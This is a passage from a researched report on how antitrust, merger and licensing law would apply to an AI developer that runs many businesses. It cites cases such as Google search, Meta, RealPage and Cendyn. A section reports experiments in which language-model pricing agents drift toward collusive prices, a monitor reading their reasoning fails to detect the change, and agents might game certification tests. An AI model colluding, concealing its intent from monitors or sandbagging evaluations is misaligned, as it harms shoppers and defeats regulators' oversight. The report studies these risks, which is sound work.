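American plaintiffs can also challenge tying and exclusive contracts as agreements that restrain trade, which requires less market power than a monopoly claim does. The example company would risk such a challenge if it sold its model to food manufacturers only on condition that they used its trains. But the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a hospital's 30% market share was too small to make a tie automatically illegal.

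Refusal to deal is the most important of the five for an AI developer, and the hardest to prove in an American court. In the leading case, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas withdrew from a joint pass with the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets for its own bundle. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner in 1985, because the jury could conclude that the owner had given up ticket sales to weaken its smaller rival. Courts have rarely extended the ruling since.

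Slawson applies the modern test to computing power by supposing that Microsoft dominates cloud computing and cuts off every AI developer except OpenAI. The excluded developers would have an easy case if Microsoft had computers standing idle, but Microsoft would have an easy defence if it used the computers to make its own AI much better. Slawson expects most real disputes to fall in between, with the defendant able to show some small improvement. Under a strict reading of the test, the defendant wins if it can offer any conceivable business reason.

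The same test would apply if the example company stopped selling its models to rival banks. Those banks could show past dealings, but the company could answer that it needed the computing power for its own bank or wanted to protect its methods. It would be safer still if it never sold a new model to any bank, because the test covers only products the defendant already sells to others. An American developer can therefore keep its best model for its own businesses with little risk under this rule.

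It could also sell the model to rival banks at a price that left them no profit. Suppose every bank charges borrowers a $50 fee to process a loan application and has other costs of $20. Rival banks pay the company $40 per application for its model, so they lose $10 on each one. The company's own bank pays only the $5 cost of running the model and makes $25. An EU authority would ask whether the company's own bank could survive if it had to pay $40, and it could not. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this kind of claim in 2009. A firm with no duty to sell to its rivals does not have to leave them a margin, provided its own retail price covers its costs.

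Predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out rivals, would probably be the company's smallest antitrust risk. American courts commonly compare the price with average variable cost, which covers expenses that rise with output. This includes the cost of running an AI but mostly excludes the much larger cost of training it. The plaintiff must also show that the company could recover its losses. If its shops lost $400 million over two years while driving out a rival, they would later have to earn that much back by charging more than a competitive price. A judge would probably doubt that they could, because new grocers could open as soon as prices rose. A company with much lower costs than its rivals can also undercut them all without selling at a loss.

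### Google and exclusive contracts

On October 20, 2020, the Justice Department and 11 states sued Google for monopolising internet search. Another 38 states and territories sued in December. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington held a ten-week trial in late 2023. On August 5, 2024, he ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside the results. Google handled 89% of American searches and nearly 95% of those on mobile devices.

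The ruling condemned Google for paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the exclusive default, not for having the most popular search engine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google spent $26.3 billion on these contracts in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Users could switch to another search engine but rarely did. About half of all American searches went through defaults covered by the contracts.

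Mehta found that the contracts kept rivals from improving. A search engine improves with data on what people type and which results they click. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of such data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built its own search index and could answer 60% of queries itself, but it closed within four years, partly because it could not get efficient distribution. The payments also gave Apple, which received $20 billion in 2022, a reason not to build its own search engine.

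Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best for their users and earned them the most. Judge Mehta accepted that quality had helped Google and that exclusive contracts are not automatically illegal, even for a monopolist. But even a monopolist with the best product is not allowed to close off the main route by which rivals could reach customers.

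Mehta ruled on remedies on September 2, 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) followed on December 5. The judgment covers generative AI because Mehta wanted to stop Google from using the same methods to protect its AI products. Google may not require phone makers to install its Gemini app as a condition of getting its app store, and it may not pay them to keep rival AI products off their phones. It may still pay to be the default, but for no more than a year at a time.

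Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search data at marginal cost and supply them with search results for five years. They may use Google's results for up to 40% of their queries in the first year, and a smaller share after that. AI developers can qualify if they plan to compete in search or search advertising. The AI terms cover only products that answer questions on a wide range of topics, so they would not apply to an AI that runs a railway.

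Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025), one reason was that lawful conduct, including good search results and steady innovation, had also played an important part in keeping Google dominant. He also rejected requests to stop Google from favouring its own AI products, and declined to impose a complete ban on payments for default placement because losing the money might hurt phone makers and small browser developers.

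Google appealed on January 16, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice and the states appealed on February 3, seeking the ban on payments but not the sale of Chrome. The department argues that AI products now threaten Google's dominance, and that Google could use its monopoly profits to remove the threat. In May, Mehta refused to suspend data sharing and the supply of search results during the appeal because both were still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear argument as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

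A developer that dominated AI assistants and paid phone makers to carry no others would now face an unfavourable precedent in the Google ruling, unless the appeals court reverses it. But that precedent depends on Google's contracts, and the same 89% share would have been lawful if users had each chosen Google without them.

### Meta and the boundaries of a market

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020. It alleged that Meta had protected a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had reviewed both purchases at the time and allowed them. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, without deciding whether the purchases had harmed competition.

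The outcome depended on which apps belonged in the market. The FTC counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, because people use them to keep up with friends and family. Meta wanted to include TikTok and YouTube. Lawyers often settle such disputes by asking whether a single seller of all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise the price by a small amount, usually 5%.

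Suppose 100 lenders each pay $10 for an AI credit check that costs $6 to provide. A single seller of all such checks would make $400. At $10.50 it would make $4.50 per lender, so the price rise would lose money if 12 or more lenders went back to human loan officers. In that case, the market would have to include the officers' work. An AI developer could use this test to argue that it competes with everyone who does the same job, and so has a small market share until most of those competitors have gone. The test can mislead if the seller already charges a monopoly price, because customers are then already close to switching.

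Meta's apps are free, so Boasberg could not apply the test directly and looked at how people had behaved. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, TikTok and YouTube gained more use than other apps. When India banned TikTok in 2020, people there used Facebook and Instagram much more. The apps had also become alike. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) reports that Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly, and Boasberg added that it would have been too small even without YouTube.

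Boasberg also required the FTC to prove that Meta has monopoly power now, because the statute the agency relied on allows injunctions only against current or imminent violations. This makes suing in a fast-changing industry risky. The FTC appealed on January 20, 2026, and argues that the court should have judged Meta's power as of the date of the lawsuit (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in late August, when *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) announced a brief supporting Meta.

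If the example company took over one market after another, its share in any of them might have changed substantially by the time of a trial. It could also point to new rivals that had used AI to enter those markets. That would be a fair defence if the rivals were real, since customers would have alternatives.

### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

Authorities abroad acted much faster when Meta closed WhatsApp to competing chatbots. In October 2025, Meta announced new terms for companies that reach customers through WhatsApp. From January 15, 2026, the terms barred developers whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app.

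Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms while it investigated a possible abuse of dominance. It used interim measures, which are temporary orders that an authority can issue before its final decision if waiting might cause serious and irreparable harm. The authority feared that users would settle on Meta's assistant before the case ended. Brazil's competition authority issued a similar order in January 2026, which Meta contested.

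The European Commission, which was investigating Meta in the rest of the EU, told the company in February that it also intended to impose interim measures. In March Meta offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe for a year in return for a fee. Part of the dispute then became about price, since a high enough fee would keep rivals out as effectively as a ban.

Meta argued in its defence that chatbots strained systems it had built for other uses, and that people could reach rival assistants through app stores and websites. In the United States, the first argument might be enough to defeat a refusal-to-deal claim, because it offers a conceivable business reason. The Italian order shows how an authority can protect access to customers before a market settles. But the order depended on Meta's strong position in messaging, and an authority could not have made a similar one against a firm with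 20% of the market.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of the delay by setting rules in advance that apply without anyone having to define a relevant market or prove dominance. The rules cover "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission has designated for particular digital services, including search engines, app stores, messaging and operating systems. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if, broadly, it has annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

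Gatekeepers have had to comply since March 2024. For instance, they may not rank their own services above rivals' services or use business customers' data to compete against those customers. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. In the United States, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred large platforms from favouring their own products in many cases, but Congress did not pass it.

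The EU's Digital Markets Act lists cloud computing and virtual assistants among the services it covers, but has no separate entry for AI models. By November 2025 the European Commission had designated no cloud service, virtual assistant or stand-alone chatbot under the Act. That month it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses even though they did not meet the user thresholds, and aimed to finish within a year. The Act can also affect AI through services that are already designated. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give rival AI developers access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

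If the Commission designated the example company's assistant, the company could not simply steer its users to its own bank. But the Act would not limit how many banks, shops or trains the company owned. A gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any digital business it plans to buy, but it does not need consent under the Act. It does not have to report a business it builds itself.

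## One AI system running many separately owned companies

The example company could also run businesses for a fee without buying them. Suppose thousands of firms let its AI set their prices, choose their suppliers and manage their staff. An authority could object that the firms have agreed not to compete, that the AI's owner now controls them, or that software cannot legally hold such a position.

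### When shared software becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree on prices, courts condemn the agreement without asking whether it did harm. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition in a relevant market. Without an agreement, Section 1 does not apply, even if shoppers pay as much as a cartel would charge.

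Competitors can also agree through a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which a central firm (the hub) coordinates the prices of several competitors (the spokes). In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised such a conspiracy among five publishers to raise e-book prices. Apple's separate contracts with the publishers would have been much harder to challenge if the publishers had not also been acting together.

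If a town's grocers agree to charge whatever an AI recommends, they are fixing prices, even though a computer chose the figures. But if each grocer uses the same AI for its own reasons, there may be no agreement between them, just as there is none between grocers who happen to use the same accountant.

Under EU law, courts can infer coordination from less. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled on a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had messaged travel agents to announce a 3% cap on online discounts. It held that judges could presume that agents who knew of the message had taken part in the scheme, unless they had distanced themselves from it.

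### RealPage

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that helps landlords set rents. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage private data on applications, new leases, renewals and occupancy, and the software used these data to recommend rents to their competitors. The software could recommend rents above a ceiling calculated from competitors' data but not below the corresponding floor.

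The department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, the software may use only public data and the landlord's own private data to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state.

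RealPage also may not require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so. If rents can exceed the ceiling by a percentage each landlord sets, they must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage. A monitor chosen by the government would check compliance for three years, and officials could inspect the software's code. The settlement would last seven years, though the government could end it after four.

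Under its settlement with the government, RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. The settlement needs a judge's approval, and in May 2026 the government was defending it in court against criticism that it was too weak. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, and a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million in those cases (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

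These terms bind only RealPage, but they suggest what the department might demand of an AI that ran competing businesses. Under similar terms, the copy that sets one grocer's prices could not use a competing grocer's private data. A developer could meet this requirement by running separate copies with separate memories. The copies would then lose some of the coordination that Dai expects from copies of one system, though they would still tend to reason alike.

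### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Several hotel companies on the Las Vegas Strip licensed Cendyn's GuestRev software, which recommended room prices at least once a day. Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. Guests sued but later dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, so the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide only whether separate licences followed by higher prices could violate Section 1.

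In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), Judge Carlos Bea held that, on the facts alleged, competing hotels did not unlawfully restrain trade by licensing the same pricing software from Cendyn. The licences did not oblige any hotel to follow the software's price recommendations, and the guests who sued did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. Bea compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. All of them might start selling late check-outs, but each would still want to win guests from the others.

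The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, it argued that the decision would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny even though experts agree that such software can raise prices. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

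Bea left open whether the result would have been different if Cendyn had shared confidential data among the hotels. The court also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding power over its prices. The example company's clients would be giving a third party that power.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit, whose territory includes New Jersey, revived a similar lawsuit against Cendyn and six casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The guests who sued allege that the hotels supplied private, real-time data on prices and occupancy, which the software pooled, according to Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026). Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) describes the two rulings as arguably in conflict. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the Atlantic City guests alleged the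 data sharing that was missing from the Las Vegas case and kept their claim that the hotels had conspired, though they still have to prove both.

California amended its antitrust law in 2025 through Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or private. It forbids using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the software's recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits under the state's antitrust law easier to start, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law does not ban shared pricing software itself, so a grocer who freely follows the software's recommendations may still be acting lawfully.

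### Higher prices without an agreement

Experiments suggest that pricing systems can raise prices even if nobody shares data or tells them to cooperate. In the best-known one, published in 2020, Calvano and colleagues had simple programs compete in a simulated market and learn by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs ended up with roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. If one cut its price, the other retaliated with lower prices for a while and then returned to the higher price. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, too many to be practical for a real shop.

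Language models begin with some knowledge of business. In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that agents based on GPT-4 soon charged more than the competitive price when told only to maximise profit. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the test with two copies of a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, each pricing for a different firm. The copies could see past prices but could not communicate. Each product cost $1 to make. At the competitive price of $1.473, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, and a monopolist would have charged $1.925. In each of 20 runs, the copies started within 5 cents of the competitive price and played 300 rounds.

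They measured collusion by the profit gain, which is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms captured. Each firm would have earned $22.30 a round under competition and $33.75 under monopoly. The copies earned $27.36, so their profit gain was (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44.

| Instruction or change to the model | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
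| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.44 |
| The same, with a warning that behaviour and thoughts would be monitored | $1.566 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.19 |
| Maximise profit, with the model's internal activity adjusted towards competition | $1.494 | 0.01 |

Telling the copies of the small model to avoid collusion made shoppers worse off, because the model became worse at pricing and charged more while earning less. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, so this failure may not apply to advanced AI. Adjusting the small model's internal activity brought prices close to the competitive level.

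The same technique could also raise the profit gain to 0.78. When another model read the copies' written reasoning, it put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% whichever way Riemer and colleagues had adjusted the copies, so an investigator who relied on that reasoning would have missed the difference. This is a problem for Crane's proposal to regulate an AI's objectives, which Crane expects to be much easier to read than its methods. The objective here was a plain instruction to maximise profit, and it did not reveal what prices the copies would charge.

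A simulated market with two identical firms and steady demand is much simpler than a city's grocery trade, and firms usually find it harder to keep prices high when there are more of them. But some evidence from real markets is consistent with the simulated result. Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

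Riemer and colleagues propose that AI agents be certified before they make decisions that affect markets. Examiners would test an agent in simulated markets against copies of itself and other agents, using secret scenarios that change often. They would judge the agent by the resulting prices and profits instead of its explanations. A firm that retrained the agent or changed its instructions would lose the certificate. But a capable agent might recognise the test and compete only until it ended, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only in laboratory tests.

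Such a certificate would be consent in the strict sense. The firm would have to show that its AI competes, whereas a plaintiff now has to prove an agreement. One objection is that human managers are allowed to watch and match each other's prices without a certificate. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law can tolerate this among people because they find it hard to sustain, and that AI removes the difficulty. Their test also depends on knowing the competitive price. An examiner can calculate that price in a simulation, but would find it much harder to tell whether a certified agent was overcharging in a real market.

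### Control by contract

Even if the firms have made no agreement, the AI's owner might have gained control of them. Under the EU's merger regulation, control can come from "rights, contracts or any other means", so a firm can acquire another without buying its shares. But under the European Commission's 2008 guidance, a contract confers control only if it gives the managing firm power similar to an owner's over the other firm's management and resources. The contract must also last a very long time, ordinarily with no right for the managed firm to leave early.

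Suppose a grocer gives the example company full authority over its shops for 20 years and cannot cancel. The Commission could treat this as an acquisition, although the companies would have to report it only if their sales met the thresholds. If the grocer can cancel at a month's notice, the contract would probably not give the example company control, even if the AI makes every decision.

The right to cancel may be of little practical use after a few years. A grocer that has dismissed its buyers and managers might be unable to run its shops without the AI. The Commission's guidance accepts that economic dependence can create control, but its examples combine a very important long-term supply contract or loan with structural links, such as a shareholding. Dependence on a software supplier alone would not normally be enough. Britain's lower standard of material influence could cover more of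 these arrangements.

In the United States, a management contract alone would not ordinarily require a filing, because nobody acquires shares or assets. The oil companies that took over EP Energy's operations too early broke the law because they had also agreed to buy the company. The example company could do the same work lawfully if it did not plan to buy the businesses it managed. A filing might still be necessary if the contract transferred the substance of ownership, for instance by giving the developer most of the profits, the risk of loss and the power to sell the business.

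### Directors shared between competitors

In the United States, Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids a person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if each has capital and retained profits above a threshold, now about $54 million. The law makes exceptions where the competing sales are small. The government does not have to prove that the shared director affected prices. The usual remedy is for that person to resign from one of the companies.

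An AI that manages two competing grocery chains creates the same danger, but the wording of Section 8 fits it poorly. The Act's definition of "person" includes corporations, so it covers the developer but not the software. But an officer is someone the board elects or chooses, and the developer is a supplier under contract. The antitrust agencies have argued that an investment firm can itself violate Section 8 by sending different employees to the boards of competing companies. A plaintiff could likewise argue that the developer serves as an officer through copies of its AI. No court appears to have decided the point, and a court that read the statute narrowly would probably reject the argument.

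In 2014 the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed letting companies appoint another company as their board, because a specialised firm might govern better than part-time directors. If a state adopted their proposal and two large grocery chains appointed the example company as their board, Section 8 would apply much more directly.

### Software as a director or owner

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, currently requires every director to be a natural person. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of its public companies, while Britain requires at least one human director. Some countries allow a company to serve as a director, but software does not count as a company.

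The rule ensures there is still someone whom shareholders can sue and a court can question, but it does not ensure that people make the decisions. Directors can hire an AI and adopt nearly all its proposals, as long as they remain responsible for overseeing the business. A grocer's three directors could approve a month of the AI's decisions in a ten-minute meeting. They might be failing in their duties, but that would not give a competition authority grounds to object.

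The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software might obtain most of the powers of a legal person through an American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC can own property, sign contracts and sue, and its founders have wide freedom to decide how it will be run. In Bayern's scheme, a person founds an LLC and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws, and under the agreement the company continues without any members. The program still has no legal rights of its own, but it alone directs a company that does.

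Under many state laws, an LLC that has no members dissolves, often after 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule in some states, and that two LLCs could own each other where it cannot. Critics doubt that judges would read the statutes so literally when legislators plainly expected people to own or control companies. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility seriously and warned that such companies would be hard to deter because courts could not imprison them.

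Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws against legal personality for AI. These laws may not stop Bayern's scheme, because it relies on the legal personality that companies already have. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by barring AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. That would matter for an AI acting on its own account, but the example company's system needs no such status, because the company can sign the contracts and collect the fees itself.

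### Grocers with 60% of a city's sales

Suppose ten grocers each have 10% of a city's sales, and six of them let the example company's AI set their prices. If the company bought those six instead, the market's HHI would rise from 1,000 to 4,000. Under the American guidelines, regulators would presume harm from the fourth purchase onward, when the index would pass 1,800. Under contracts that the grocers can cancel, the index stays at 1,000 because each grocer is still a separate firm.

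The AI could nevertheless have much the same reason to raise prices as an owner of all six shops. If one grocer charges more and loses 90 shoppers, who spread evenly among the other nine grocers, 50 of them go to the AI's five other clients. A grocer acting alone would count all 90 as lost, but a system that maximised its clients' combined profits would count only 40, so it would find more price rises worthwhile.

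Section 1's ban on price-fixing is the rule most likely to stop this, since merger control and the rule on shared directors probably would not apply. A grocer has little reason to hire a manager that gives up the grocer's sales for a rival's benefit unless it expects the rival's manager to do the same. Judges treat conduct that makes sense only as part of a joint plan as evidence of an agreement. Pooled private data would strengthen the case, as in Atlantic City. California law would also make it easier for plaintiffs to start a lawsuit, and the company would break that law if it coerced a grocer into adopting its prices.

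The company could greatly weaken the case by giving each grocer a separate copy, telling each copy to maximise only that grocer's profit, and using no competitor's private data. If the grocers had also signed up independently and could override any price, Section 1 would probably not apply, even if the six copies learned to keep prices high.

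## Licences and permits: for regulated industries and for AI models

Six grocery chains may let one AI manage them without seeking approval, provided they do not fix prices. If six banks did the same, the arrangement could require prior approval from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Fed presumes that a company controls a bank if a contract lets the company direct or significantly influence the bank's general management or core policies, even if it owns no shares. Unless the company rebuts that presumption, taking on such a contract without the Fed's prior approval is unlawful.

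Merger control probably would not cover such a contract. Banking law covers it because legislators wanted supervisors to know who runs a bank, whether or not competition suffers. Laws of this kind would impose the clearest consent requirements on the example company, but they differ widely among its four industries.

| Industry | Consent needed to buy a firm, besides merger control | Consent needed to start one | Numerical limit |
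|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Federal Reserve | Bank charter, deposit insurance and Federal Reserve approval of the parent | 10% of national deposits and 10% of financial companies' liabilities, for growth by acquisition |
| Freight rail | Surface Transportation Board, except for an outsider's first railway | Surface Transportation Board, to build a line | None |
| Electricity | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and usually a state commission | State and local permits, and federal permission to sell wholesale at market prices | None nationally; 20% of generating capacity in Texas |
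| Groceries | None | Local permits | None, apart from limits on alcohol licences in some states |

### Banks and the 10% limits

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company must apply to the Fed before it gains control of a bank. A quarter of any class of voting shares always counts as control, and a smaller stake can count if it comes with board seats or large contracts. The Fed considers competition, the applicant's finances and managers, the needs of the communities the bank serves, its defences against money laundering, and the stability of the financial system, so it can reject an applicant that satisfies the antitrust agencies. The Act also generally bars a bank's owner from commercial businesses such as railways and shops, which would be a bigger obstacle for the example company than any of these tests.

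Founding a bank is no easier, because the company would need a charter from a federal or state regulator and deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and would still need the Fed's approval to become the bank's parent.

Even when a purchase needs prior approval, officials may have to act before a deadline to stop it. If the Fed has not decided within 91 days of receiving a complete record, the law treats the application as granted, though the Fed can ask for more information before accepting the record as complete. In the euro area, a buyer needs approval to acquire 10% or more of a bank, but may go ahead if the authorities do not object in time.

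The Fed may not approve the purchase of a bank in another state if the buyer would then hold more than 10% of all deposits in American insured banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also bars a financial company from buying another if the combined company would have more than 10% of all financial companies' liabilities, which include bonds and other borrowing as well as deposits.

Suppose the example company's bank has 7% of national deposits and wants to buy a bank in another state that has 4%. The Fed must refuse, because the total would be 11%. But if the company's bank attracts the same customers by paying higher interest, it reaches 11% without breaking either limit or asking for approval.

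JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of deposits in 2023, so it could not have bought a healthy bank in another state. But the limits exempt failing banks, and in May of that year regulators sold it First Republic, which had just failed. A banking crisis could therefore give a very large firm its best chance to buy, when few others could afford to.

Both limits are caps on acquisitions. A cap on size would forbid a bank from exceeding 10% by any means, so a successful bank would have to turn depositors away or sell branches. There is a reasonable case for capping only acquisitions, since a bank at a size cap would no longer gain by offering savers better terms. But an acquisition cap does little to restrain a firm whose main advantage is that it can grow cheaply without buying other firms.

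### Railways

Two railways need approval from the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, to merge, as does a company that already controls one railway and wants to buy another. A company that controls no railway can buy its first without the Board's approval, as Warren Buffett's conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway did in 2010 when it bought BNSF, one of the largest American railways. The example company could do the same with only an ordinary merger filing. It would need the Board's approval to buy a second railway or build a new line, though the Board must allow a new line unless it finds the line contrary to public convenience and necessity.

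Regulators judge a merger of large railways by whether it is consistent with the public interest. Under rules from 2001, the applicants must show that their merger would enhance competition, whereas in an ordinary merger case the government must show that competition would suffer. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern are the first to face these rules in full. Their $85 billion merger would create the country's first transcontinental railway, and workers, shippers and rival railways oppose it, according to *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America’s Biggest Rail Merger* (Baratta, 2026).

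Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern announced their merger in July 2025, and the Surface Transportation Board rejected their first application as incomplete in January 2026. On August 18, the Board adopted a schedule for reviewing a revised application. Opponents asked it to deny that application without a full review, but it refused in September, according to Progressive Railroading's *STB denies motions seeking summary denial of UP-NS merger*. The merger had only reached the review stage after almost fourteen months, whereas SpaceX closed its purchase of Cursor 59 days after signing.

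The public-interest test also gives applicants a reason to bargain with people who have no role in an antitrust case. The Board has to consider the interests of railway employees, so an agreement that protects their jobs can help an application. When Union Pacific (2026) announced that the Board had refused to dismiss the application, it also publicised a jobs-for-life agreement with a union.

Approval by the Board also protects the companies, because federal law then exempts them from the antitrust laws as far as necessary to carry out the merger. The Justice Department can argue against a merger before the Board, but it cannot sue under the Clayton Act after approval. In 1996 it opposed Union Pacific's purchase of Southern Pacific, and the Board approved the purchase anyway. A firm that the Board favoured might therefore be safer from antitrust suits than a firm that needed no approval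 to merge.

### Electricity and groceries

An electricity company generally needs authorisation from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) before it transfers control of interstate transmission lines, or of power stations that sell wholesale, if they are worth more than $10 million. FERC considers the effects on competition, prices and regulators' ability to regulate. It also checks that the utility's customers would not subsidise the new owner's other businesses. FERC normally has 180 days to decide and can extend this by up to 180 more. If it has not decided by the deadline, the application counts as granted.

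The rule on subsidies is relevant to Dai's merged monopoly, which would sell electricity to its own shops at cost. If households then paid more to cover the utility's fixed costs, regulators would have grounds to object, however large the gain in efficiency. The company might answer that running a freezer that would otherwise stand idle leaves no one worse off, and it could be right, but it would have to convince the regulators before closing the deal.

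Most states also require their own commission's approval when a local utility changes owner. Some commissions require only that customers be no worse off, while others require a clear benefit. In 2016 Hawaii's commission rejected NextEra's proposed $4.3 billion purchase of the state's main electricity company because NextEra had not shown that the deal served the public interest. NextEra sold no electricity to households in Hawaii, so an antitrust agency would have found the deal much harder to block.

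If the example company built power stations instead, it would need state and local permits and FERC's permission to sell wholesale at market prices. FERC treats a 20% share of the local wholesale market as one warning sign of market power, and a company above that level must show that it can safely charge market prices. Texas goes further and bars a power generation company from owning and controlling more than 20% of the generating capacity in a power region, even if it built every plant itself.

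Groceries are at the other extreme. A new shop needs a food permit and planning permission, and perhaps a licence to sell alcohol, but no regulator decides who may own a supermarket chain. Some states limit how many alcohol licences a company can hold. Massachusetts, for example, allows at most nine for shops, but a chain could still open a tenth shop that sold everything except alcohol.

### Licensed professions

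Many occupations also require a licence, including those of doctors, lawyers, electricians and hairdressers. A little over a fifth of American workers hold one, according to surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with about one in twenty in the early 1950s. States issue most of these licences, and generally only humans can qualify.

An AI can usually do much of the work if a licensed person takes responsibility for it. Suppose a radiologist who used to write 50 reports a day now checks 500 that an AI has drafted. The hospital needs a tenth as many radiologists, and a doctor still signs every report. But the doctor has less than a minute for each one in an eight-hour day. The licence then protects patients only to the extent that somebody limits how many reports one doctor may sign.

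In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which the start-up Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for some long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the trial excludes controlled drugs. Utah had to relax its rules to permit this, so Doctronic had the state's consent in the strict sense. In August 2025, by contrast, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, though therapists may still use it for administrative work.

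Licensing laws can also limit who owns a practice. Most states forbid non-lawyers to own a law firm, though Arizona allows it, and many restrict companies from practising medicine. Investors in medicine often get round this with a contract under which a doctor owns the practice on paper and a management company is paid to run nearly everything except the treatment. The example company could do the same, and its AI could then help run thousands of practices that the company does not own. No occupational licence limits the share of a profession's work that one firm's AI may do.

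### Waymo's permit

A regulator can also use a permit to restrict a business after it has opened. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test its cars without drivers and to deploy them commercially. On November 11, 2026, the DMV added a ban on freeway driving to both kinds of permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

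Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found the problem had recurred despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the incidents at the construction site and that there were no collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the freeway restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

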